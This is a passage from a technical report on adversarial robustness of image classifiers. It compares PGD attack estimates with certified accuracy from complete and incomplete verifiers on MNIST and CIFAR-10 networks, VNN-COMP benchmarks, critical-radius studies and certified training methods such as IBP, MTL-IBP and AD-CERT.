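This suggests that a developer could make a network look more robust than it is by training it so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the radius, where PGD tends to miss them. Training against PGD at a fixed radius might unintentionally have some of the same effect, though the experiment doesn't test that.

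The two small MNIST CNNs at ε = 0.1 show that attack accuracy can reveal little about the interval below it. They have the same architecture and nearly the same PGD accuracy, 95.90% after adversarial training and 95.89% after certified training. The complete verifier settled every image for the network with certified training but left 300 undecided for the one with adversarial training, where PGD missed between 11 and 311 adversarial images. These figures therefore don't show which network is more robust.

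### Nine networks and a faster search

The certificates in that table date from 2017 and 2018. By 2021, verifiers could prove far more, and *Beta-CROWN* compares several generations of them on the same images. The first set of results covers nine networks, with 1,000 test images for each dataset, at the radii used in earlier papers. kPoly and PRIMA are the multi-neuron verifiers mentioned earlier. The last column is the PGD accuracy minus β-CROWN's certified accuracy.

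| Network | CROWN | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | PGD | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP 5×100 | 16.0% | 44.1% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% | 14.3 |
| MNIST, MLP 8×100 | 18.2% | 36.9% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 20.0 |
| MNIST, MLP 5×200 | 29.2% | 57.4% | 69.0% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 12.7 |
| MNIST, MLP 8×200 | 25.9% | 50.6% | 62.4% | 73.5% | 91.1% | 17.6 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 15.8% | 34.7% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 0.5 |
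| MNIST, ConvBig | 71.1% | 73.6% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 35.9% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 42.1% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1% | 24.5% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 0 |

The verified figure changed most for the MNIST network ConvSmall. For 574 of the 1,000 images, CROWN could not prove robustness and PGD found no adversarial example. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 569 of these robust, in an average of seven seconds per image, so PGD can have missed adversarial examples for at most five. CROWN alone verified only 15.8% of the images, although the true figure was above 72%.

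On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the share of images proved robust equalled the share that withstood PGD, so the network's exact robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is 24.8%. PGD missed no vulnerable images, and even plain CROWN came within seven images of the exact count.

The gaps remained wide for the fully connected MNIST networks (MLPs). Although these are the smallest networks in the comparison, between 127 and 200 images remained undecided on each. The researchers treated them differently from the other networks, spending 80% of the time budget on a mixed-integer solver that tightened the bounds on hidden neurons before branching began. The average time was still 86 to 103 seconds per image, compared with 16 seconds or less for each convolutional network.

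The proofs also give a minimum for how much of the difference between the CROWN and PGD results came from loose bounds. Among the nine networks, this minimum was lowest for MLP 8×100, where the results differed on 638 images and β-CROWN proved 438 of them (69%) robust. The other 200 images could all be robust, or PGD could have missed adversarial examples for some of them.

### Which improvement closed the gap?

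*Beta-CROWN* reports a second set of results for seven networks that other researchers had trained without regard to any verifier. These results cover the first 200 test images, with ε = 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the six CIFAR-10 networks. They include intermediate methods, so they show roughly what each improvement contributed. Fast-and-Complete, the branch-and-bound verifier without split conditions, had a time limit of three minutes in these tests.

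| Network | CROWN | α-CROWN | PRIMA | Fast-and-Complete | β-CROWN | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 14.0% | 44.5% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 21.5% | 38.0% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5% | 45.0% | 53.5% | 51.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
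| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0% | 38.5% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 50.5% | 57.5% |

(For CNN-B-Adv-4, the paper gives the PGD figure as 63.5% in one table and 63.0% in another, a difference of one image.)

On the MNIST network, CROWN proved two of the 200 images robust, and PGD failed to break 153. Optimising the slopes raised the number proved robust to 28. PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints proved 89 and β-CROWN's search proved 141, which left 12 images undecided. On the CIFAR-10 networks, slope optimisation gained at most 1.5 points, and nearly all further gains came from branch and bound or multi-neuron constraints.

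The paper also ran a linear program with the same optimised bounds on the hidden neurons. It proved exactly the same percentage of images robust as α-CROWN on all seven networks, as the theory of the convex relaxation barrier predicts. The linear program took between 40 and 1,451 seconds per image on average, depending on the network, while α-CROWN took less than six. Using a slower solver on the same relaxation would therefore not improve the 21.5% result on CNN-B-Adv.

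Semidefinite programming did not close the gap either. SDP-FO, a verifier that uses this tighter kind of relaxation, needed more than 20 hours per image and certified 43.4% on the MNIST network, compared with β-CROWN's 70.5%. *Beta-CROWN* takes the SDP-FO figures from the original paper, and they can't all come from the same 200 images, because a percentage of 200 images must be a multiple of 0.5 and 43.4 is not. Small differences between SDP-FO and the other verifiers could therefore come from the choice of images, but the 27-point difference from β-CROWN is too large for that.

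The widest remaining gap is on CNN-B-Adv, where β-CROWN proved 46.5% of the sampled images robust and PGD failed to break 65.0%. The 18.5-point difference is 37 images, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. The paper's upper limit comes only from 200-step PGD, so its figures do not show how many of the 37 have adversarial examples.

Other experiments suggest that most of the 37 unsettled images are robust. PGD missed adversarial examples for fewer than 2% of images on the small CIFAR-10 CNN at the same radius, and its miss rate would have to be almost ten times higher on CNN-B-Adv to explain the whole gap. CROWN's bounds are also much looser on CNN-B-Adv than on networks with certified training, so proofs require more search. But the small CNN had a different architecture and training, so its result may not carry over. Only more proofs or adversarial examples could settle which of the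 37 images are robust.

### A simple pipeline against the competition winner

A more recent comparison is between SuperSimple, the VNN-COMP 2026 entrant that runs only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound and further constraints. SuperSimple's developer built it partly to find out how many competition cases need anything more sophisticated. The two tools ran on machines of equal cost, SuperSimple's with 64 virtual CPUs and α,β-CROWN's with a GPU, so their results reflect hardware as well as algorithms.

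Two of the competition's benchmarks consist of robustness cases for image classifiers, including CIFAR-10 networks. Falsifying a case means returning a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | Tool | Proved | Falsified | No accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cora_2024, 180 cases | SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 33 |
| cora_2024, 180 cases | α,β-CROWN | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| challenging_certified_training_2026, 60 cases | SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |
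| challenging_certified_training_2026, 60 cases | α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |

On cora_2024, the simple pipeline settled 147 cases and the winner settled 152. Four of the five extra answers were proofs. On the other benchmark, the two tools falsified the same number of cases, and the difference of 27 was entirely in proofs. Using a stronger verifier therefore changed the number of proofs much more than the number of counterexamples, which is consistent with the older studies.

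The totals for the competition's regular track, which also includes many tasks unrelated to images, show the same imbalance. Ladner and colleagues list 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs for SuperSimple, against 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple returned 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of this difference arises because SuperSimple has results for only 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN has results for 24.

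### What the case selection does to these counts

The 25 proofs in 180 cases do not amount to a certified accuracy of 14%. The cases in cora_2024 involve nine networks with the same architecture, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For each dataset, one network had ordinary training, one had IBP training and one had another form of robust training, so the total mixes networks trained for robustness with networks that were not. The benchmark's description includes neither the radii nor the method used to choose the images.

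The designers also wanted to reward fast verification, and the time limits average only 30 seconds per case. A short limit narrows the difference between the two tools, because branch and bound has little time to improve on the first bounds. With an hour per case, α,β-CROWN might have proved many of its 28 unanswered cases, while SuperSimple stops after running α-CROWN even if time remains.

challenging_certified_training_2026 selects its cases explicitly, which changes the meaning of the counts even more. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 cases for each of six networks, four for CIFAR-10 and two for TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. He then drew ten cases per network according to how long the verifier had taken.

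| Time in the selection run | Cases per network | Cases in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| no answer after 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

The best verifier had therefore already timed out on 30% of the benchmark cases, although it timed out on only about 5% of the full set. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, timeouts made up 1.3% of the test images but 30% of the benchmark cases. The competition also allowed an average of only six minutes per case, less than the selection run did. α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 cases unanswered, which is unsurprising under these conditions, and that count is a poor measure of how wide the gap is on a whole test set.

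SuperSimple's result of zero proofs needs the same caution. Images that CROWN or α-CROWN can prove robust would mostly fall into the fastest group, which contributes only 12 cases, some of which have counterexamples instead. A method could therefore prove a large share of the test set robust and still prove none of the benchmark's cases. Weighting each group by its share of the test images would not fix this, because the fastest group probably contains most of those images but has only two cases per network. The benchmark does show that branch and bound can prove many cases on which the simpler bounds fail.

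Some other benchmarks, like the vision-transformer one in the first section, deliberately exclude images that CROWN can verify. For two networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, the designers discarded every image that plain CROWN could verify and kept a small proportion (about 18%) with known adversarial examples to catch unsound tools. They filtered the TinyImageNet benchmark in a similar way. This filtering lowers SuperSimple's number of proofs, so the 27% above exaggerates how far it would fall behind on ordinary test sets.

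### Using the search as an attack

The undecided images make it unclear how many adversarial examples PGD misses. Branch and bound can help, because a complete verifier also works as an attack. In each subcase, β-CROWN runs the network on the input where the lower bound is lowest, so it can test parts of the region that PGD did not reach.

On every network, the mixed-integer verifier found an adversarial example for each image where PGD had found one, and for others that PGD had missed. On the small MNIST CNN at ε = 0.4, it found adversarial examples for 976 more images, so PGD's robust accuracy figure of 60.78% was nearly ten points too high. The verifier took about five seconds per image on average, and could settle the whole test set in about 14 hours on eight CPU cores.

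A complete search can also be a worse attack than PGD if the solver is slow. Tjeng and colleagues repeated their test of the small MNIST CNN at ε = 0.1 with two free solvers instead of the commercial Gurobi. The first column of numbers counts only images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation.

| Method | Images with an adversarial example | Exact robust accuracy lies between |
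|---|---|---|
| Verifier with Gurobi | 249 | 95.62% and 95.62% |
| Verifier with Cbc | 241 | 95.18% and 95.70% |
| Verifier with GLPK | 161 | 92.70% and 96.50% |
| PGD and the earlier certificate | 222 | 94.18% and 95.89% |

With GLPK, the complete verifier reached the time limit on almost 4% of the images. It found fewer adversarial examples than PGD, and its interval was wider than the one from PGD and the incomplete certificate together. A verifier that runs PGD first, as α,β-CROWN does, finds at least as many adversarial examples as PGD even if its solver is slow.

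The competition totals are harder to interpret as a test of PGD. α,β-CROWN returned 175 more counterexamples than SuperSimple in the regular track, but these could come from a stronger attack, faster hardware or the search. One benchmark also contains counterexamples that its designers planted to be hard for PGD to find. On the two image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN returned only one more counterexample than SuperSimple. This is weak evidence that PGD misses few adversarial examples there, because α,β-CROWN left 50 cases unanswered, which would include any adversarial examples that both tools missed.

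## Do the methods agree on the smallest perturbation that fools a network?

Accuracy at a fixed radius records only whether each image has an adversarial example within that radius. An image's critical radius is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. Attacks give an upper bound on this distance, and sound verifiers give a lower bound. On networks small enough for a solver to compute the exact value, a combination of seven attacks overestimated it by 2% to 4% on average, but PGD alone overestimated it by 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10.

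### The critical radius

In the notation of the first section, the critical radius of an image x is

r(x) = min of ‖x′ − x‖∞ over all valid x′ with m(x′) ≤ 0,

where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The network is robust on x at every radius below r(x) and at no other. If the network already misclassifies x, the critical radius is 0. Exact robust accuracy at radius ε is therefore the share of test images with r(x) > ε, so a list of critical radii gives the accuracy at every radius at once. The reverse doesn't work. An accuracy of 75% at one radius says nothing about whether the other 25% of images fail just inside that radius or almost immediately.

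In the example network, doubling both inputs doubles the outputs of both hidden neurons, so the smallest margin within radius ε is c − 2ε, and the critical radius is c/2. CROWN's bound becomes c − 3ε and IBP's becomes c − 4ε.

| | c = 1.9 | c = 2.5 | c = 3.5 | c = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP proves radii below | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| CROWN proves radii below | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
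| Critical radius | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

PGD with enough random starts and steps finds an adversarial example at any radius of c/2 or more, so its estimate would be exact here. If it starts at the centre, it gives no upper bound.

### Narrowing the interval

Binary search can find the smallest perturbation that fools a network because the allowed regions are nested. A proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, and an adversarial example at one radius also counts at every larger one. Salman and colleagues bounded critical radii this way, using PGD for the upper bounds and linear programs for the lower bounds, but they tested only ten samples from MNIST and CIFAR-10 because their tightest linear program took so much computation. These bounds usually leave a gap, which a complete verifier can close.

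If CROWN has proved a radius of 0.8 for the input with c = 2.5, and PGD has found an adversarial example at distance 1.6, the verifier repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval.

| Radius tested | Smallest margin | Answer | Critical radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 0.8 and 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | proof | 1.2 and 1.6 |
| 1.4 | −0.3 | adversarial example | 1.2 and 1.4 |
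| 1.3 | −0.1 | adversarial example | 1.2 and 1.3 |

A timeout at 1.2 would leave the interval at 0.8 to 1.6, because it provides neither a proof nor an attack. The search can still try radii on either side. If the verifier also times out at 1.1 and 1.3 but proves robustness at 1.0 and finds an attack at 1.4, the final interval runs from 1.0 to 1.4, four times as wide as it would be without the timeouts. Timeouts tend to cluster like this because the smallest margin is close to zero near the critical radius, so only very tight bounds can prove robustness there.

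Some complete verifiers, including MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier from Tjeng and colleagues, can avoid the search by minimising the distance directly.

### Twelve MNIST classifiers

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, propose reporting the whole distribution of critical radii instead of a single accuracy figure. They first studied 12 fully connected MNIST classifiers with ordinary training that are common in verification research. For each network, they kept the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, which left 2,301 network-image pairs.

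For each pair they searched 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, using the branch-and-bound verifier BaB with an hour of CPU time per query. The search ran two queries at once, at radii that split the remaining range into three equal parts. A proof of robustness at the larger radius made the smaller query unnecessary, and an adversarial example at the smaller radius made the larger one unnecessary. On the training images, this search took an average of 1.9 hours of elapsed time per image, compared with 2.7 for an ordinary binary search, but used 25% more processor time. Timeouts or other errors widened the final interval for only 61 of the 2,301 pairs.

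Bosman and colleagues report that 11 of the 12 distributions are consistent with a log-normal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the critical radii are normally distributed. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects a curve if the largest vertical gap between its cumulative distribution and that of the data is too big to be due to chance. With at most 100 images per distribution, a failure to reject is fairly weak evidence. When they repeated the test on five networks with 400 images each, it no longer supported the log-normal curve. They attribute this to the test becoming very sensitive in large samples, especially when the data are rounded to a grid. That may be right, but the same thing would happen if the log-normal curve were only an approximation. It would be unwise to estimate accuracy at a given radius from the fitted curve without checking some images at that radius.

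The distributions themselves don't depend on the fit, and they show patterns that accuracy at a single radius would miss. For example, which of two networks is more robust can depend on the radius. On the training images, a network called net was robust on 100% of its correctly classified images at ε = 0.012, compared with 93% for relu_4_1024. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. The order still reverses if misclassified images count as failures, as they do elsewhere in this report. The figures are then roughly 99% for net and 86% for relu_4_1024 at the smaller radius, and 49% and 61% at the larger one.

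An image that is hard to perturb successfully on one network may be easy on another. The rank correlation between two networks' critical radii for the same test images averaged 0.39, and for net and relu_4_1024 it was only 0.13. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions of critical radii also differ significantly between classes in most of the MNIST cases they examined, so an overall accuracy can hide digits that are much less robust than the rest.

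The method gets worse quickly on harder networks. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, Bosman's group switched to α,β-CROWN and allowed an hour per query. The verifier answered none of the queries for 47% of the test images. For the others, the gap between the largest radius proved robust and the smallest radius at which the verifier found an adversarial example averaged 0.046, which is larger than the usual test radius of 8/255 (about 0.031).

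An attack would take far less computation than a verifier. Bosman and colleagues used verifiers throughout, and they note that other researchers estimate the size of the smallest perturbation with attacks such as PGD, which give no guarantees. The size of the error depends on the attack and the network, and two studies have measured it against exact values.

### Reluplex against the Carlini–Wagner attack

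*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to check an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Unlike PGD, this attack has no fixed radius and instead minimises a combination of the distance and a loss that measures how far the image is from receiving a chosen wrong label. The study tested ten MNIST images with all nine wrong labels for each, giving 90 cases per network. An image's critical radius is the smallest distance across its nine wrong labels.

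The network had three hidden layers of 24 neurons each and an accuracy of 97%. A second version was adversarially trained with PGD. Each binary search started from the distance the attack found and stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.001, which takes about six queries from a distance of 0.04 and eight from 0.2.

| Network | Cases | Attack's mean distance | Mean distance after the search | Mean reduction |
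|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |

The rows for all 90 cases make the attack look better than it is, because when Reluplex timed out, the group used the smallest adversarial distance found by then, which may still be well above the minimum. The 38 finished cases on the ordinary network aren't a fair sample, since the attack's mean distance on the 52 unfinished ones works out at about 0.078, nearly twice that of the finished ones.

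Individual errors were often much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. For one image of a nine on the adversarially trained network, it was between 21% and 47% below, depending on the target label. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradients that initially led away from the nearest adversarial example. The attack reached that example when its first step was a small one towards it, but random first steps did not help much. The same problem probably explains PGD's failure on MNIST image 1365.

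The attack was much better at comparing the two networks than at measuring single distances. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack increased by a factor of 4.3. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the exact minimum distance, by 12.8% on average.

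### UG100

*Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022) introduced UG100, a dataset of exact distances for far more than ten images, and *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) analysed it. UG100 covers three network architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. Each architecture was trained separately with ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, and a version of adversarial training that also makes ReLUs more stable, which gives 18 trained networks.

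Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks, including PGD and random noise, on every image and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then used MIPVerify to find the true minimum, allowing up to two hours for the main run on each case. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours. The table shows averages over the nine networks for each dataset.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 2,241 | 2,269 |
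| Cases without a proven minimum | 11.95% | 16.30% |
| Mean overestimate, all seven attacks | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Mean overestimate, PGD alone | 10.98% | 19.36% |
| Mean overestimate, DeepFool alone | 21.59% | 6.11% |
| Error below 1/255, all seven attacks | 79.81% | 98.40% |
| Error below 1/255, PGD alone | 51.83% | 77.23% |

DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 and one of the worst on MNIST. Combining attacks helps here for the same reason as in AutoAttack. More computation helped less than combining attacks did. A faster set of parameters, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, gave overestimates of 4.65% and 2.04%.

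PGD's 19% error on CIFAR-10 is mostly small in absolute terms, because the distances are so short that more than three-quarters of its errors were below one brightness level (1/255). Distances are larger on MNIST, so a smaller percentage error can be a larger absolute one. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, the seven attacks together overestimated the distance by 8.76% on average, and by more than 1/255 on about half the images. On all six architectures, the combined attacks had a larger percentage error after PGD adversarial training than after ordinary training, which is inconvenient because people most want to measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

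Several features of the dataset limit how far these averages generalize. They exclude the cases that MIPVerify could not finish, which made up nearly 44% of cases for one CIFAR-10 architecture with ordinary training. Nobody knows whether the attacks did better or worse on those. The networks are also very small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 ones classify only 32% to 56% of test images correctly. UG100 measures the distance to any change of label, so it includes images that the network already misclassifies. The critical radius as defined here would be zero for those images.

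The attack's errors were predictable. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances on average. Marro and Lombardi also fitted lines meant to lie above the true distance for only 1% of images. For each of the 18 networks, the actual share on held-out images was between 0.9% and 1.2%. A correction like this could give useful estimates for thousands of images after a solver has measured a few hundred. However, the corrected distance is no longer a bound in either direction, and fitting the line requires exact distances for that network.

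### Why a few per cent can change the verdict

At a chosen radius ε, an attack reaches the wrong verdict exactly when

r(x) ≤ ε < the attack's distance.

If the chosen radius ε is 0.1, overestimating a true distance of 0.2 by 50% doesn't change the verdict, because the image is robust at that radius either way, but overestimating a true distance of 0.099 by only 2% does. The number of wrong verdicts therefore depends on how many images have a true distance just below ε, which the average error doesn't measure.

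The same attack error can distort one network's accuracy about twice as much as another's, as a rough calculation with Bosman's two networks shows. On net, the share of robust images fell by 51 points between ε = 0.012 and ε = 0.04, or about 1.8 points for every 0.001. Suppose the critical radii are spread evenly over that range and an attack overestimates all of them by 4.09%. At ε = 0.04, it would miss the adversarial examples of images with a critical radius between 0.0384 and 0.04, so its accuracy figure would be about 3 points too high. With PGD's 10.98% error, the figure would be about 7 points too high. On relu_4_1024, where fewer images fail in that range, the same errors would add about 1.5 and 4 points. These figures are only illustrations, because real errors vary from image to image.

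The distance found by an attack helps identify which images to check with a complete verifier. If the distance is at or below ε, the adversarial example already proves that the network is not robust at ε for that image. If it is slightly above ε, a verdict of "robust" could easily be wrong, so the image is a good candidate for the verifier. But if the attack's distance is accurate, ε is also close to the critical radius, where the verifier is most likely to time out.

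## Which MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks can be verified in practice?

A verifier times out on images whose critical radius is too close to the test radius. Looser bounds widen the range of radii that are too close, and how loose the bounds are depends on how the network was trained. On networks trained with recent certified training methods, a verifier can decide nearly every MNIST image, even at ε = 0.3, but it leaves between 1% and 14% of the CIFAR-10 test set undecided. Adversarially trained networks of the same architecture are often more accurate, but verifiers can prove very little about them at the usual radii.

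### What training does to the bounds

Give x₂ a trainable weight s in the two-input example network, so that the margin becomes

m(x₁, x₂) = c − ReLU(x₁ + s·x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − s·x₂).

The original network has s = 1. For every s from 0 to 1, the smallest margin in the square is c − 2, so s does not affect whether the network is robust. Increasing s loosens the bounds, which are c − 2 − s for CROWN and c − 2 − 2s for IBP. The table gives these values for c = 2.5, along with the cross-entropy loss at the worst input and the loss computed from the IBP bound.

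| s | Exact smallest margin | CROWN | IBP | Worst-case loss | IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.47 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Ordinary training computes the loss at the centre, where the margin is c, and adversarial training computes it at the worst input PGD finds, where the margin is c − 2. Neither margin depends on s, so gradient descent on either loss leaves s unchanged. The IBP loss, however, falls as s shrinks, and by s = 0.2 even plain interval bounds are tight enough to prove robustness.

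At s = 0 the margin no longer depends on x₂. If x₂ helps to classify other images, the network will get some of them wrong. Certified training can reduce clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) in this way.

Both neurons in this example stay unstable, but training can also make neurons stable. In the first layer, without clipping, the half-width of a neuron's input interval is r = ε Σ|wⱼ|, so smaller weights can bring r below |z₀| and make the neuron stable. If ε = 0.1, z₀ = 0.5 and the absolute weights sum to 8, then r = 0.8 and the neuron is unstable. If training halves the weights without changing z₀, r falls to 0.4 and the neuron becomes stable. Minimising an IBP loss tends to reduce r because wide intervals loosen the final bound. Many certified training methods also add an L1 penalty, which reduces r directly by shrinking the sum of the absolute weights.

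A VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark called relusplitter isolates the effect of unstable neurons. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the designers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify. One can, for instance, replace a neuron that always passes on its input z with

ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t,

which also equals z. If t lies inside the neuron's interval, both new ReLUs are unstable. The designers allow three times as long for the rewritten cases.

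Tjeng's verifier left 300 images undecided on the small MNIST network with adversarial training and none on the one with certified training, probably because the second network has both tighter bounds and fewer case splits.

Verifying ordinarily trained networks at the usual radii is often easy only because an attack immediately finds adversarial examples for most images. Melis and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks to imitate the outputs of adversarially trained ones, using only unperturbed images. The accuracy of these two networks under AutoAttack was 30.72% at ε = 2/255 and 0.52% at 8/255, so no sound verifier could certify higher accuracy at those radii.

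### IBP training and MTL-IBP

IBP training replaces the loss on an image with the loss in the worst case that the intervals allow. If Lᵢ is the IBP lower bound on the true class's score minus the score of rival i, the training loss is

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−Lᵢ)), summed over the rival classes.

Interval bound propagation computes an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees a low loss everywhere in the allowed region. But the intervals widen from layer to layer, so a deep network starts training with bounds too loose to be useful. Later versions of the method choose the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate.

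Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, consistently works worse than IBP training. They cite two explanations from earlier research. One is that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous as the weights change, and so harder to minimise. The other is that IBP training pushes the network towards weights for which intervals are nearly exact, as in the example with s, while training with other relaxations does not.

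Pure IBP training still constrains the network more than robustness requires. MTL-IBP mixes it with adversarial training:

L = (1 − w)·L_PGD + w·L_IBP, with w between 0 and 1.

L_PGD, the loss on the adversarial image that PGD finds, is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The mixture is no longer guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on that loss. Any later proof is still sound, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

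SABR computes the IBP loss over a small box around an adversarial image instead of the whole allowed region. TAPS trains the first part of the network with IBP and the rest with adversarial examples.

Melis and colleagues propose AD-CERT, a certified training method that keeps the IBP term and changes the adversarial one. An adversarially trained teacher assigns class probabilities to the unperturbed image, and the student learns to match them on the perturbed one. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the true class's score and the others grows, but with the teacher's probabilities it is lowest at a finite gap. For example, if the teacher assigns 80% to one class and 10% to another, the student's scores for them should ideally differ by log 8, about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the objective smoother, though their experiments measure accuracy,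 not smoothness.

Melis's group tried eight weights for the IBP term on TinyImageNet, ranging from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering the weight raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the weight was too small to keep the bounds tight. A developer who tunes this weight by attack accuracy alone could therefore end up with a network that verifiers can prove little about.

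### The price in clean accuracy

Melis and colleagues compare these methods on seven-layer convolutional networks, taking the IBP and MTL-IBP figures from CTBENCH. In the CIFAR-10 results below, the certified accuracies of the adversarially trained networks come from the ten-image samples discussed in the first section.

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
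| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | not given | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | not given | 64.41% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | not given | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | not given | 35.41% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Compared with adversarial training, IBP training lowers clean accuracy by 21 points at radius 2/255 and 25 points at 8/255. At 2/255, MTL-IBP recovers about half of the lost accuracy, and its certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher than IBP's. At 8/255, it recovers less than a quarter of the lost accuracy, and its certified accuracy is almost the same as IBP's.

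AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by 0.43 points at 8/255, which is too small to mean much. AD-CERT certifies 35.84% in one of the paper's comparisons at that radius and 35.60% in another, a difference of about half that lead.

On MNIST, certified training lowers clean accuracy only slightly. At ε = 0.1, adversarial training reaches 99.47% clean accuracy, IBP 98.87% and AD-CERT 99.25%. AD-CERT's accuracy is 98.55% under attack and 98.53% certified, a difference of two images in 10,000. At ε = 0.3 the difference is 66 images. At that radius, the adversarially trained network scores 93.83% under attack, while AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 93.98%. AD-CERT is therefore more robust at ε = 0.3, because it is proven robust on more images than the adversarially trained network classifies correctly under attack. The same comparison is inconclusive at ε = 0.1 and at both CIFAR-10 radii.

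SortNet, an architecture without ReLUs, can do better than any of these networks. It limits how much any change in its input can change its output. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it has 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy. This certified accuracy is higher than AD-CERT's accuracy under attack, so SortNet is more robust at that radius. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

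### A thousand seconds per image

More recent MTL-IBP networks are more accurate but still hard to verify. They include the four CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark challenging_certified_training_2026, two called CNN-7 and two wider versions. Ladner and colleagues give the full results of the benchmark's selection run, in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image. The upper limits in the last column count every timeout as robust.

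| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timeouts | Exact robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% and 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% and 74.61% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% and 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% and 35.92% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CNN-7 has higher clean and certified accuracy than AD-CERT, although it uses the older MTL-IBP loss. Training settings evidently matter as much as the choice among recent losses.

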